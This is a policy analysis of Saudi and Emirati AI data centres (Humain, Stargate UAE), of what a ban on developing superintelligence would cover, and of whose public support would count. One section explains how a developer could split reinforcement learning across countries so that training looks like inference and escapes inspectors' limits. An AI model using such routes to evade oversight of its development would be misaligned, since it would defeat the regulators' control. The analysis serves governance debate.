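The Saudi state wants to build AI infrastructure without paying for all of it. Reuters (2025) reported that in October 2025 the PIF was preparing to shift away from giant property developments and invest more in areas such as logistics, minerals, AI and data centres. But the fund wants the companies it owns to rely on it less. A finance adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that this was partly why Humain planned to list on the stock market.

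If Humain's data centres cost as much as Stargate UAE, about $30 billion per gigawatt, 3 GW would cost roughly $90 billion. Aramco's cash would cover less than 3% of that. Alvarez & Marsal gives a lower estimate for the whole country of up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if companies deliver about half of the capacity they have announced.

Humain signs a tenant first, then uses the contract to persuade lenders and outside investors to pay for construction. It is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic data-centre fund, and a separate fund would buy the chips. Signing tenants first is a sensible way to avoid empty buildings, but it depends on firm contracts, and the Nebius agreement and much of the Nvidia expansion are preliminary.

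Humain still relies partly on state money. In November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Arab News. A little under half is for chips that will draw about 25 MW. The rest is for substations and grid connections that could eventually support up to 1 GW, so the government is funding the power supply well before the computers that would use it.

Humain also invests in its potential customers. Amin plans a venture fund of $10 billion or more, which will back only companies that promise to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the country. In an early example, Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, which was preparing to use Saudi compute at about the same time. Such deals can bring in real business, but they make the tenant list weaker evidence that foreign companies would choose Saudi Arabia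 without such investment.

Amin has said he wants to list Humain in Riyadh and New York by 2029, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) notes that the company has announced no definite timetable or size for the listing. A listing could matter for the public-support condition because a company that sells shares in New York has to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, which can include dependence on a few big customers. Investors might then learn more about who uses Humain's data centres than Saudi citizens have learned from their government.

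### How Humain's aims differ from G42's

Like G42, Humain has American partners, but it talks much more about owning everything itself, from data centre to application. Amin called the company "completely independent, resilient and sovereign", according to Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*.

That is hard to take literally. Humain's chips come from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and the most advanced ones need American export approval. Amin's narrower claim, that Saudis run the infrastructure and write much of the software, is more plausible. He also promised that the world's largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) would be available in the kingdom by 15 December 2026. He did not make clear whether Humain had trained the model or would only host it.

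Humain is also relying on many tenants at several sites, whereas Stargate UAE depends heavily on OpenAI. Humain therefore loses less if one tenant leaves, but its arrangement is harder for a regulator to supervise because more companies use the compute.

G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cites. Humain prefers to raise money from infrastructure funds and a stock market listing. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that both companies were trying to stay within the American AI ecosystem and keep their access to chips. So they probably differ less in how independent they are than in how they talk about independence.

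### The attack on Riyadh airport

The war reached Riyadh, Humain's home city, in October 2026. On 10 October the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, attacked the city's international airport, killing at least 13 people and injuring more than 300, The National reported. Khaleej Times' *Saudi Arabia postpones 'Davos in the Desert' conference amid Houthi attacks* (2026) gives at least 18 deaths, perhaps because that figure covers all the strikes on the airport that month. The Houthis had also hit the headquarters of Aramco, which was about to become Humain's second shareholder.

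The airport closed, and on 19 October the organisers of the Future Investment Initiative postponed it to 2027. The kingdom uses this annual Riyadh conference, which had been planned for 26 to 29 October, to present its projects to foreign investors. Amin was due to speak. The organisers said only that they wanted the event to have its "full scale" and quality, but a consultant told AFP that executives were very hesitant to travel, according to The Straits Times' *Saudi flagship investment conference pushed to 2027 after Houthi attacks*. Large banks and private-equity firms had privately raised the same concern with the head of the PIF.

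Humain lost its most important sales event of the year, the conference where in 2025 it had made its preliminary agreement with Aramco and announced partnerships with Google and Amazon. But its existing deals went ahead. Within days it announced the Nebius agreement and the Nvidia expansion at an Nvidia conference in Berlin. Aramco completed its purchase on 1 November, and the loans from the National Infrastructure Fund followed.

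Those deals mostly involved the Saudi state or companies that were already negotiating with Humain. The attack is more likely to deter new foreign investors, whose money Humain needs for the rest of its programme.

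## When hosting computers counts as developing superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on "development" but does not define the word. Hardin's press release partly clarifies its scope. Hardin criticises companies for racing towards smarter-than-human AI, and writes that the Statement's supporters still want controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. The organisers therefore have no obvious objection to most of what Gulf governments do with AI today. But the release does not mention the companies that own the buildings or rent out the chips, although nobody could develop a superintelligent system without them.

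### Five activities at an AI site

Companies at a large AI site can do five different things:

- Owning the site means holding the land, the buildings or the chips.
- Operating it means keeping the machines powered, cooled and connected, and assigning them to customers.
- Serving a finished model means running it for users who send it questions or tasks.
- Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
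- Running research agents means setting AI systems to do AI research themselves, by writing code, designing experiments and analysing the results.

One company can have more than one role at a data centre. In its profile *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Under the 2025 plan, OpenAI would also help operate the site.

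In ordinary English, owning a site does not count as developing what is made there. A landlord who rents a laboratory to a drug company has not developed the drug. The comparison weakens when the owner designs the building around one tenant's research, as the owner of a gigawatt AI cluster more or less has to. Operators are a little closer to being developers, because they can see how hard the chips are working and can switch them off, though they may know nothing about the model.

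Serving a finished model does not make it more capable, for example when OpenAI's software checks food-import papers for Abu Dhabi officials. The fees help pay for OpenAI's research, but if that counted as development, buying a ChatGPT subscription would too.

Training is the clearest case of development, but the Statement covers superintelligence, and someone who trains a small Arabic chatbot is not developing that. Large training runs are harder to classify because nobody can be sure beforehand how capable the result will be. A regulator could consider the developer's aim, but developers can easily deny that they are aiming for superintelligence. The regulator could instead use the scale of the run, which is easier to measure.

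*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets limits based on the scale of training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to superintelligence research, and they wrote this draft treaty to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because, they say, nobody knows what scale is dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

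### Why inference is the hard case

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would first find out whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. That is a sensible first step, but modern training methods make the two harder to tell apart.

The main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer software can check, such as writing code that must pass certain tests. The model writes many attempts and the software scores them. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

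In reinforcement learning, writing the model's attempts is inference, and it can use most of the computing. xAI indicated that it used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as on the model's initial training.

The two halves of the process don't have to happen in the same building. Chips in Abu Dhabi could generate the attempts and send the text to Texas, where other chips would adjust the parameters and send back an updated model. To the operator in Abu Dhabi, the workload would look much like a busy chat service. If inspectors counted only the operations in Texas towards a limit on training, the developer could move much of the work abroad and stay under the limit.

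Better algorithms would make models more capable even if training runs stayed the same size, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict some research. They note that large technology companies already say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. An AI research agent looking for a better algorithm would mostly use inference, along with some experiments that may be too small to need approval.

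A site used only for inference could run a huge number of such agents. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), writing one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. At a tenth of their rated speed, 100,000 of the chips intended for Stargate UAE could then write about 125 million tokens a second, enough for 2.5 million agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The sizes of the leading models are secret, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if it is ten times too high, 1% of the capacity would support thousands of agents.

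A ban on large training runs would be enough to prevent superintelligence only as long as training such a system requires a very large run. Much AI research aims to get more from the same amount of computing, so smaller runs may eventually be enough.

A better test is whether the output of the computation is used to make the next model. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning would count as development, as would the work of research agents, but answers to customers would not. A chat service that keeps its users' conversations for training falls somewhere in between. The drawback is that the owner of the site may not know where the output goes, although the developer does.

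### How long a frontier-sized run would take

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could roughly match the biggest known training run of 2025 in about two months. This estimate depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that goes into useful work.

If the site ran 100,000 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of capacity, it would perform 10²⁰ useful operations a second. As of September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4. The site would take about 58 days to perform that many.

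The chip count is an estimate because the companies gave no number of servers when they announced the project, as The New Arab reported. A rack of 72 GB300 chips, the type they chose, draws very roughly 140 kilowatts, so 200 MW would run about 100,000 chips. In Humain's latest order, 14 MW will run about 6,000 chips of a similar generation, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At that rate, 200 MW would run about 86,000.

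The speed above agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, which is twice as high because it counts 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. Epoch expects the first 200 MW to equal 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that it uses as a unit. By its own conversion, that is about 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 5 × 10¹⁵ for each of 100,000 chips. The GB300 does 8-bit operations, which are less precise, twice as fast as the 16-bit operations that developers have traditionally used for training. A developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic might therefore finish in half the time.

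The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Unless a row says otherwise, it assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% use.

| Case | Chips | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 100,000 | 58 days |
| The same, with 8-bit arithmetic | 100,000 | 29 days |
| The same, at Humain's power per chip | 86,000 | 67 days |
| The same, if half the work is reinforcement learning at 10% use | 100,000 | 145 days |
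| Humain's first cluster with xAI | 18,000 | About 320 days |
| Full 1 GW cluster, on Epoch AI's projection | Equal to about 2 million H100s | 7 days |

The fourth row is probably closer to current practice than the first, because chips do less useful work per second when a model is generating attempts than when a program is adjusting the model's parameters.

These times are for a 2025 training run. Most leading developers don't publish the scale of their training, and frontier runs in late 2026 are probably larger. A run that needed five times as many operations would take about 290 days on the first phase, which is too slow to be attractive. A developer would also need to use all the chips for one job, with fast connections between them. The dispersed layout that Emirati officials are considering would make that harder in later phases. Reinforcement learning would be affected less, because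 the chips that generate the attempts can be far apart.

The calculation also does not estimate how much computing superintelligence would take. But it does show that the site would be large enough for serious training, even if it were called an inference centre. The site would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours.

This is still hypothetical. In its update of 23 November 2026, Epoch AI listed no computing power in use at the site. It projected that the first two buildings would be running by 1 December, but its newest satellite image was a year old.

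### Models made in the Gulf

Both countries have trained their own models, but none is a frontier model. The table lists the newest main versions as of early 2026, with size measured by number of parameters.

| Model | Makers | Version and size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre | Falcon-H1R, 7 billion (January 2026); the largest Falcon had 180 billion (2023) | Trained from scratch, the largest on rented Amazon chips |
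| Jais | G42, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American chip company Cerebras | Jais 2, 70 billion (December 2025) | The first Jais was trained from scratch on a Cerebras machine in California |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI, with G42 | K2 Think V2, 70 billion (January 2026) | The first version built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba; V2 uses MBZUAI's own base model |
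| ALLaM | The Saudi Data and AI Authority, then Humain | 34 billion (August 2025) | Several early versions built on Meta's Llama 2 |

Independent evidence of their quality is patchy. The institute's 180-billion-parameter Falcon scored 68.7 at its release in September 2023 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, just ahead of Llama 2 at 67.4. The leaderboard covered only models that anyone could download, so it left out GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

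Researchers at ETH Zurich re-examined the first K2 Think in September 2025. They found that some of the maths problems in its published results were also in its training data, and they could not confirm the claim that it matched much larger models. Jais has done well on AraGen, a leaderboard for Arabic, but G42's AI subsidiary helped create it.

There is even less evidence about ALLaM. Fortune (2025) describes it as designed to beat competitors at Arabic, which is a reasonable aim for a national model but much narrower than outperforming all humans at everything. Humain's public chatbot, Humain Chat, is built on ALLaM. The business magazine Amwal reports that Humain is also using Nvidia's open Nemotron models to train it, though Amwal discloses that AI tools helped write the article.

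The number of operations used in training gives a rough comparison between these models and the frontier. A standard estimate is six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, the largest Falcon, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4 took about 130 times as many. The newer Gulf models have fewer parameters and were generally trained on more text, but there is no evidence that they come near Grok 4's scale.

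Gulf officials don't seem to be trying to win that race with models of their own. The Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, expects "a few predominant models in the world", Cabral reports. Al Olama presents the UAE as a partner for countries that want to build models under their own control.

The largest Falcon model would still exceed the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit nearly fourfold. A ban based on scale would stop the UAE from repeating a project it completed in 2023, even though nobody considered the resulting model superintelligent. Scher and colleagues would accept that restriction because training methods improve, so a run of the same size produces a more capable model each year.

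A ban based on location would also be misdirected, because companies can train models outside their home countries. G42 and its partners trained the first Jais in California, while xAI hopes to train an American model in Saudi Arabia. Data centres can be foreign-owned too. Humain, a Saudi state company, plans to build some in the United States with an American company, Global AI, according to Amwal.

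### What the companies have said about training

OpenAI has been vague about training models in the Gulf. When it announced Stargate UAE, it spoke of "frontier-scale" computing, and in May 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected the wider campus to serve both training and inference. OpenAI's more recent statements are almost entirely about using its models. In November 2026 its regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, listed energy, government, investment and AI deployment as the areas of cooperation and mentioned training only for employees, according to *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM.

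The same emphasis appears in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 the country's communications minister and Sam Altman discussed "enabling AI inference centers globally", according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Minister of Communications Meets with OpenAI CEO to Strengthen Partnerships in AI* (2025).

None of this is a promise not to train. OpenAI will probably have better places for its biggest runs, since Epoch AI projects that a single Stargate site in Texas will have the computing power of 4.2 million H100s by the end of 2028, about twice the projection for Stargate UAE in early 2028. But a developer short of computing power could use Abu Dhabi for reinforcement learning and accurately describe that as inference.

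xAI and Humain have been much more open. Humain (2025) put training first among the uses of their planned 500 MW site. In a second release the same day, Humain described a first cluster of about 18,000 GB300 chips that would support "the training of future Grok models" and also serve as an "inference outpost". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the deal to investors as a hosting opportunity for Humain, Fortune reported.

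Those 18,000 chips would need most of a year to repeat Grok 4's training, so "support" probably means contributing to runs that xAI does mainly in the United States. This work could well be reinforcement learning, but there has been no public sign that it has begun.

Humain says less about its other tenants. The "advanced AI workloads" of its unnamed American client could be anything from a video service to research agents.

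### What a ban on development would reach

On a narrow reading, "development" means a training run meant to produce superintelligence, and only the company doing the training is a developer. On a wide reading, it means any work whose results go into building such a system, including reinforcement learning and automated research, and owners and operators who knowingly supply the computing are developers too.

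| Activity in the Gulf | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models checking permits in Abu Dhabi | Allowed | Allowed |
| Luma AI generating videos on Saudi chips | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training Falcon, Jais, K2 Think or ALLaM | Allowed | Allowed if the developer's aim decides; banned above 10²⁴ operations if scale does |
| Owning or operating Stargate UAE | Allowed | Banned if the company knows that the site is helping to build superintelligence |
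| Training future Grok models in Saudi Arabia (planned) | Banned only if a run is meant to produce superintelligence | Banned if the models are steps towards it |
| Running agents that do frontier AI research (none announced) | Allowed | Banned |

As far as public information shows, the narrow reading would not restrict anything now running in the Gulf. It would also restrict very little elsewhere, because a developer can describe each new model as one more product until one turns out to be superintelligent. The wide reading makes more sense for a ban meant to take effect before that happens.

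Even the wide reading would stop almost nothing that companies have confirmed they are doing in the Gulf today. It would mainly affect xAI's Saudi plan. Whether it applied to Stargate UAE would depend on what OpenAI runs there, and the same chips could serve schools in the morning and, at night, generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning. A regulator would have to inspect the chips' use repeatedly, because it could change after the building was approved.

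## Whose support would count

A ban on any of these activities would last until there was "strong public buy-in", and the *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves open whose. For a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh there are at least four plausible answers:

- **Citizens of the host state**, in whose name its government claims to act.
- **All residents of the host state**, including the foreigners who live under its laws and near the site.
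- **Citizens of the developer's home state**, usually the United States, who elect the legislators responsible for regulating it.
- **Everyone in the world**, because a superintelligent system could affect people who have no connection with the Gulf or the United States.

In most countries, the citizens and the residents are largely the same people. In the UAE roughly nine residents in ten are foreigners.

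### How many people each answer includes

The UAE had 11,294,243 residents in 2024, according to the official totals reproduced in *UAE*, a table from the Gulf migration research programme GLMM. The government has published no breakdown by citizenship for any year since 2010. GLMM's *UAE- A methodology for estimating the Emirati and non-Emirati populations (2010-2022)* starts from the 2010 breakdown, adds each year's Emirati births and subtracts the deaths, which gives 1.33 million Emiratis in 2022, or 12.9% of residents. GLMM warns that nobody can assess how accurate this estimate is, partly because the 2010 figure was itself a projection from the 2005 census.

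Other estimates are lower. The UAE Government's *Preserving the Emirati national identity* gives "around 1 million" citizens in a population of about 10 million at the end of 2021, although that may be 1.3 million rounded down. An estimate for 2010 put foreigners at 88.5% of residents, and so citizens at 11.5%. The true share is probably between 10% and 13%.

Saudi Arabia publishes separate figures for citizens and foreign residents. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia’s population grows to 35.3M in 2024* (2025) reports, from official data, that 19.6 million of the country's 35.3 million residents in 2024 were Saudis. DataSaudi, the economy ministry's statistics platform, still showed the 2024 total as its latest in November 2026.

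| Country | Residents in 2024 | Citizens | Foreign residents | Source of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 11.3 million | About 1.4 million (12%) | About 9.9 million (88%) | GLMM's 2022 estimate, extended by two years at the same growth |
| Saudi Arabia | 35.3 million | 19.6 million (55.6%) | 15.7 million (44.4%) | Official statistics |

Suppose that citizens are 11% of the UAE's residents and that 90% of them support superintelligence. Those supporters would make up about 10% of all residents. The government could truthfully announce 90% support among its citizens without anyone knowing what the other 89% of residents thought. For a majority of all residents, about 45% of foreigners would have to agree too. Support from 60% of foreigners would produce a 53% majority even if every citizen refused.

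In Saudi Arabia, 90% of citizens would be 50.04% of residents, a bare majority. These totals include children, who would not normally vote or answer a poll. Children under 15 make up 22.5% of the Saudi population, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi population reaches 35.3 million in 2024, majority under 65* (2025). Many foreigners come to work without their families, so Saudis are probably a smaller share of adults than of all residents.

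Emirati and Saudi citizens together number about 21 million, or roughly one in 400 of the world's people. Americans are about 4%.

### Two principles for deciding who has a say

A referendum could not settle which of these publics is the right one, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it, and before that who could take part in that decision, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and they have proposed two main principles to solve it.

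The all-affected principle is that "everyone who is affected by a decision should be able to influence that decision" (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). An earlier version, by the political scientist Robert Dahl, covered only governments. Most of the theorists in Fung and Gray's collection extend it to other organisations, including companies. That matters here because a company decides what to train at a data centre, even if a government licensed the chips.

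The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version in a 2007 article, "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives". According to Fung and Gray, he concluded that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. The word "possibly" matters because nobody can know whom a decision will actually affect before someone makes it.

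The main objection is that this lets nearly everyone vote on nearly everything. Dahl noticed the problem himself, and recalled a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should be able to take part in US elections. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's version is the only coherent one, but that it is useless for drawing the boundaries of electorates, which was the principle's original purpose.

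Goodin (2011) replies in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal democracy would not limit who could vote but would limit what they could vote on. In *Global democracy*, Goodin (2010) answers the charge that a world electorate is wildly unrealistic. He points out that the Reform Acts, which extended the right to vote in Britain, came very late in the country's move to democracy, so the lack of a world electorate today is a poor reason to give up on global democracy. Fung and Gray add that outsiders can have weaker kinds of influence than a vote, such as a right to speak at a council or a duty on decision makers to examine how outsiders would be affected.

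The objection is also much weaker for superintelligence than for most decisions, because a technology that might cause human extinction could affect everyone. A school in Dubai, by contrast, affects few people outside its neighbourhood, so it would be absurd to consult the whole world about it.

The all-subjected principle counts the people a state coerces, who are usually a smaller group. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) defends a version in which the coercive use of political power must "be democratically justified to all those over whom it is exercised". Those people must have a real opportunity to take part, as free and equal persons, in deciding how the state uses its power. Even perfectly fair laws would fail this test if an enlightened autocrat simply issued them.

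Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, counts people as subject to coercion if a state uses physical force against them or credibly threatens to, even if they don't want to do what it forbids. A law against murder, for example, threatens even people who would never kill. He concludes that the United States must justify its border controls to foreigners as well as Americans, including Zambians who have no intention of going there.

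Critics object that democracy needs a people with a definite membership, since otherwise there is no group to govern itself. Abizadeh replies that no people can have chosen its original membership by a democratic vote (the boundary problem), so an existing list of citizens cannot settle who deserves a justification. He accepts that the world may have separate states, but he wants citizens and foreigners to control borders jointly, or to delegate that control to a single state through shared institutions.

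The theorist David Miller objected that border controls prevent people from doing something without coercing them. Abizadeh answered him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). On Miller's reasoning, an American refusal to sell chips to a Gulf company would probably also count as prevention, and so would not need the agreement of people in the Gulf.

The all-subjected principle gives developers a claim to a justification for a ban on superintelligence, because a ban plainly coerces them by threatening punishment. Awkwardly, it gives no clear claim to a justification to people whom superintelligence might put out of work or kill by accident, because building a computer system is not coercive, at least until somebody uses it to control people.

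A defender could reasonably reply that whoever controlled a superintelligent system might be able to coerce everyone else, and that it would then be too late to ask them. But this reply extends the principle from people who are coerced now to people who might be coerced later, which brings the principle very close to Goodin's position.

Both principles also assume that democracy is desirable. Abizadeh says that his argument applies only to people already committed to democracy, and an absolute monarch can reject that commitment. Fung and Gray suggest that the all-affected principle could still help a democrat work out what kings owe their subjects if kings are going to rule for a long time. A Gulf ruler can ignore the principle, but then his claim to have met the public-support condition will convince few people who accept it.

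### The argument for asking the whole world

The case for the largest public is short:

1. Superintelligence would gravely affect everyone in the world.
2. People whom a decision would gravely affect have a right to a say in it.
3. Therefore, the support of a single nation is not enough.

Premise 1 is uncertain as a prediction, because developers may never build superintelligence, or governments may restrict it so tightly that life in many countries changes little. But it is very hard to deny as a claim about what could happen. Superintelligence could change the value of work and the balance of military power everywhere, even if nobody lost control of it.

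Premise 1 also applies to the ban, because if superintelligence would cure diseases, prohibiting it would gravely affect the people who went on dying of them. The premise gives the world a claim to a say in the whole decision, including whether to impose a ban, but it doesn't justify keeping a ban in force while people decide. Supporters of the *Statement* need a separate argument for that, and the best one is probably that people can lift a ban later but cannot reverse an extinction.

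Premise 2 is false if it has no exceptions. An employer who hires one applicant may gravely affect all the others, yet nobody thinks the unsuccessful applicants should vote on the decision. But the employer has a right to choose whom to hire, while a developer has no obvious right to put other people's lives at risk.

Fung and Gray use a closer comparison from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if every American approved, the people facing the storms would have a strong complaint that nobody had asked them.

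A narrower version of premise 2 avoids most of the exceptions. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* bases people's right to a say on their essential interests in developing themselves and determining their own lives. Superintelligence would meet this narrower standard too if the dangers in the Future of Life Institute's preamble are real, since they include disempowerment and the loss of freedom, dignity and control.

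The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a single nation cannot give outsiders their say. That is true at present, because foreigners cannot vote in American elections or expect an answer if they petition Abu Dhabi's ruler. Other countries could change this by authorising one government, or a treaty body, to decide for them, much as Abizadeh would let the world delegate border control, but they have not done so.

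The conclusion also does not give each nation a veto, and "a say" can mean much less than a vote. In a world vote that counted each person equally, India and China would together have about a third of the votes, while the citizens of the two Gulf monarchies would have about a quarter of one per cent. Such a vote would include the foreigners whom a citizens-only vote leaves out, but the host state's own population would have almost no influence on the result.

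Unequal votes could correct this. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affected their interests compared with other people's. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among decisions as they choose. Under either rule, people who live beside a data centre could have more influence over it than people on another continent. But somebody would have to measure the stakes or run the voting system, and a government could easily manipulate either.

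Even with these qualifications, the argument rules out treating American or Emirati support alone as sufficient, though it leaves open whether either is necessary.

### A builder, a neighbour and an American voter

The four answers give different results for three people with some connection to a Gulf data centre.

| Public | Migrant worker who builds the site | Resident exposed to attack | American voter |
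|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the host state | Left out | Included only if a citizen | Left out |
| All residents of the host state | Included while living there | Included | Left out |
| Citizens of the developer's home state | Left out | Left out, unless American | Included |
| Everyone in the world | Included | Included | Included |

A Bangladeshi labourer on one of Humain's building sites would be in an ordinary position in Saudi Arabia. DataSaudi counted 2.1 million Bangladeshis there in 2022, the largest group of foreigners, and 3.3 million construction employees of all nationalities in the second quarter of 2026. In the private sector, 5.7 million foreigners and only 57,000 Saudis do work classed as elementary, such as labouring and cleaning, according to EnterpriseAM's *Saudi private sector grows to 13.6 mn* (2026). Nearly 88% of the foreigners earn less than 4,000 riyals (about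 $1,070) a month.

Neither a vote of Saudi citizens nor a vote of Americans would include this man. The all-subjected principle supports including him, because he lives under Saudi law and the state can deport him. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* challenges that conclusion by arguing that a state owes democratic legitimation only to people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. He came by choice and will probably leave when the job ends.

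That is a fair reason to deny him a vote on Saudi road tolls, which will soon stop affecting him. But superintelligence would still affect him after he went home to Bangladesh, so it is a poor reason to deny him a say on that. It is also a poor reason to exclude foreigners who were born in the Gulf or have lived there for decades.

The exposed resident could be an Indian accountant with a flat near the first Stargate UAE site. After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's buildings, she has good reason to fear another attack. The all-affected principle gives her a strong claim to a say in where the site is built and how it is defended, stronger than that of an Emirati who lives 200 kilometres away. The all-subjected principle does not distinguish between them, because both live under the same laws and the missiles would come from a foreign state. The all-affected principle is clearly the better test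 here. An Emirati-only vote would exclude her, although a strike would endanger her as much as her Emirati neighbours.

However, if every UAE resident had an equal vote, foreigners could outvote citizens by about eight to one on the future of the citizens' own country. Abizadeh, who generally opposes closed borders, accepts that a vulnerable minority may need some control over entry to keep newcomers from dominating it. A similar argument would justify some extra protection for Emiratis, such as requiring majorities of both citizens and foreign residents to agree, but it would not justify ignoring the foreigners completely.

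The American voter has a claim because the chips went to Abu Dhabi under an export licence from the US government, which acts in his name. He will never see the site and runs almost no risk from an attack on it, but if the chips helped to build something disastrous, he would share some responsibility for the decision to export them in a way that the labourer would not.

This is a good reason to let American voters refuse permission for the chips, but not to let them accept a danger on behalf of people in the Gulf or approve superintelligence for the rest of the world.

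### Consent to a data centre and consent to superintelligence

The accountant's main concern is a building, while the *Statement* is about a technology. Someone can agree to one and refuse the other.

| | Supports building superintelligence | Opposes building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts a local data centre** | Wants the technology and is content to have part of the work done nearby | Wants jobs, better public services or Arabic AI, and nothing more powerful |
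| **Refuses a local data centre** | Wants the technology but fears missiles or higher electricity bills | Objects to both |

A government that asked only about the data centre could not distinguish the two groups in the top row. If 90% of Emiratis welcomed Stargate UAE, most of them could still oppose superintelligence.

The two decisions also involve different publics. The people who live near a site have the strongest claim to a say over it, whatever their nationality. Everyone has a claim to a say over superintelligence, and on that question the neighbours' agreement counts no more than anyone else's, though their local risk is an additional reason to ask them. The labourer has a claim in both decisions, but his claim over the site weakens once he leaves.

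Consent to a site also depends on what people think it is for. Residents who accepted a data centre for banking apps would not thereby have agreed to its use for training AI models or running AI research agents. It would be reasonable to ask them again before the use changed, because the new use could make the site a more valuable military target. Even if they accepted the extra danger, that would not authorise the developer to build superintelligence.

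## What could show public support where rulers are not elected

Whichever of these publics counts, someone would have to show that it agreed. Instead of election results, the Emirati and Saudi governments can point to consultative councils, open audiences with rulers, an online platform for comments on draft laws, and surveys that record some of the highest levels of trust in the world. Some of this evidence is stronger than critics of the Gulf monarchies might expect, but nobody collected it to find out whether people want superintelligence.

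### Four tests of real support

Medical researchers deal with a similar problem. A signature on a form does not show that a patient has agreed to join a trial if her doctor hid the risks or threatened to stop her treatment. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, also lets her leave the trial at any time without reprisal. The same ideas suggest four tests for a whole public:

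- **Information:** people know what they are agreeing to, including the main risks.
- **Safe refusal:** people can say no, and urge others to, without fear of punishment.
- **Effect:** a "no" from enough people would stop or change the project.
- **Withdrawal:** people can change their minds later, and the project would then stop.

A good opinion poll can pass the tests of information and safe refusal and so measure accurately what people think, but it gives them no power over the project. Approval comes closer to consent when it also passes the tests of effect and withdrawal. "Buy-in" could mean approval or consent, and someone who takes it to mean only approval can drop those last two tests. A ruler who planned to go ahead whatever people thought could then meet the public-support condition if people happened to approve.

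Evidence of public opinion in democracies also has limits. The Americans who answered Bryson Gillette's poll could safely oppose superhuman AI, but they had read only a short description of it, and their answers were not binding. They can still campaign and vote on the issue.

### The Federal National Council

The UAE's advisory assembly, the Federal National Council, has 40 members. The rulers' courts in the seven emirates appoint half of them, and an electoral college in each emirate elects the other half, according to the UAE Government's *The Federal National Council*. The rulers also choose who sits in the electoral colleges. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that studies elections, therefore lists the UAE as having "no direct elections" in *Electoral system for national legislature*.

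The number of electors grew from 6,595 in 2006 to 224,279 in 2015 and 398,879 in 2023, when it equalled roughly three in ten Emiratis, counting children. MDWiki's *2023 Emirati parliamentary elections* gives 175,487 votes cast, a turnout of 44%, so fewer than 2% of the country's residents voted. Foreigners have no vote, although according to the official account each member represents the UAE's "entire population".

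The membership of the colleges changes at every election, so a ruler could leave out someone who caused trouble last time. A voter who knows this has a reason to be careful, even if no ruler has ever done it.

The FNC can amend or reject federal bills and question ministers. Members are not accountable for opinions they express in the chamber, which is more protection than ordinary residents have. But the constitution lets the president issue a law that the FNC has rejected if the Federal Supreme Council approves. The cabinet can also block a general debate by declaring it contrary to the country's highest interests. The FNC therefore does fairly well on safe refusal, at least for its members, but badly on effect.

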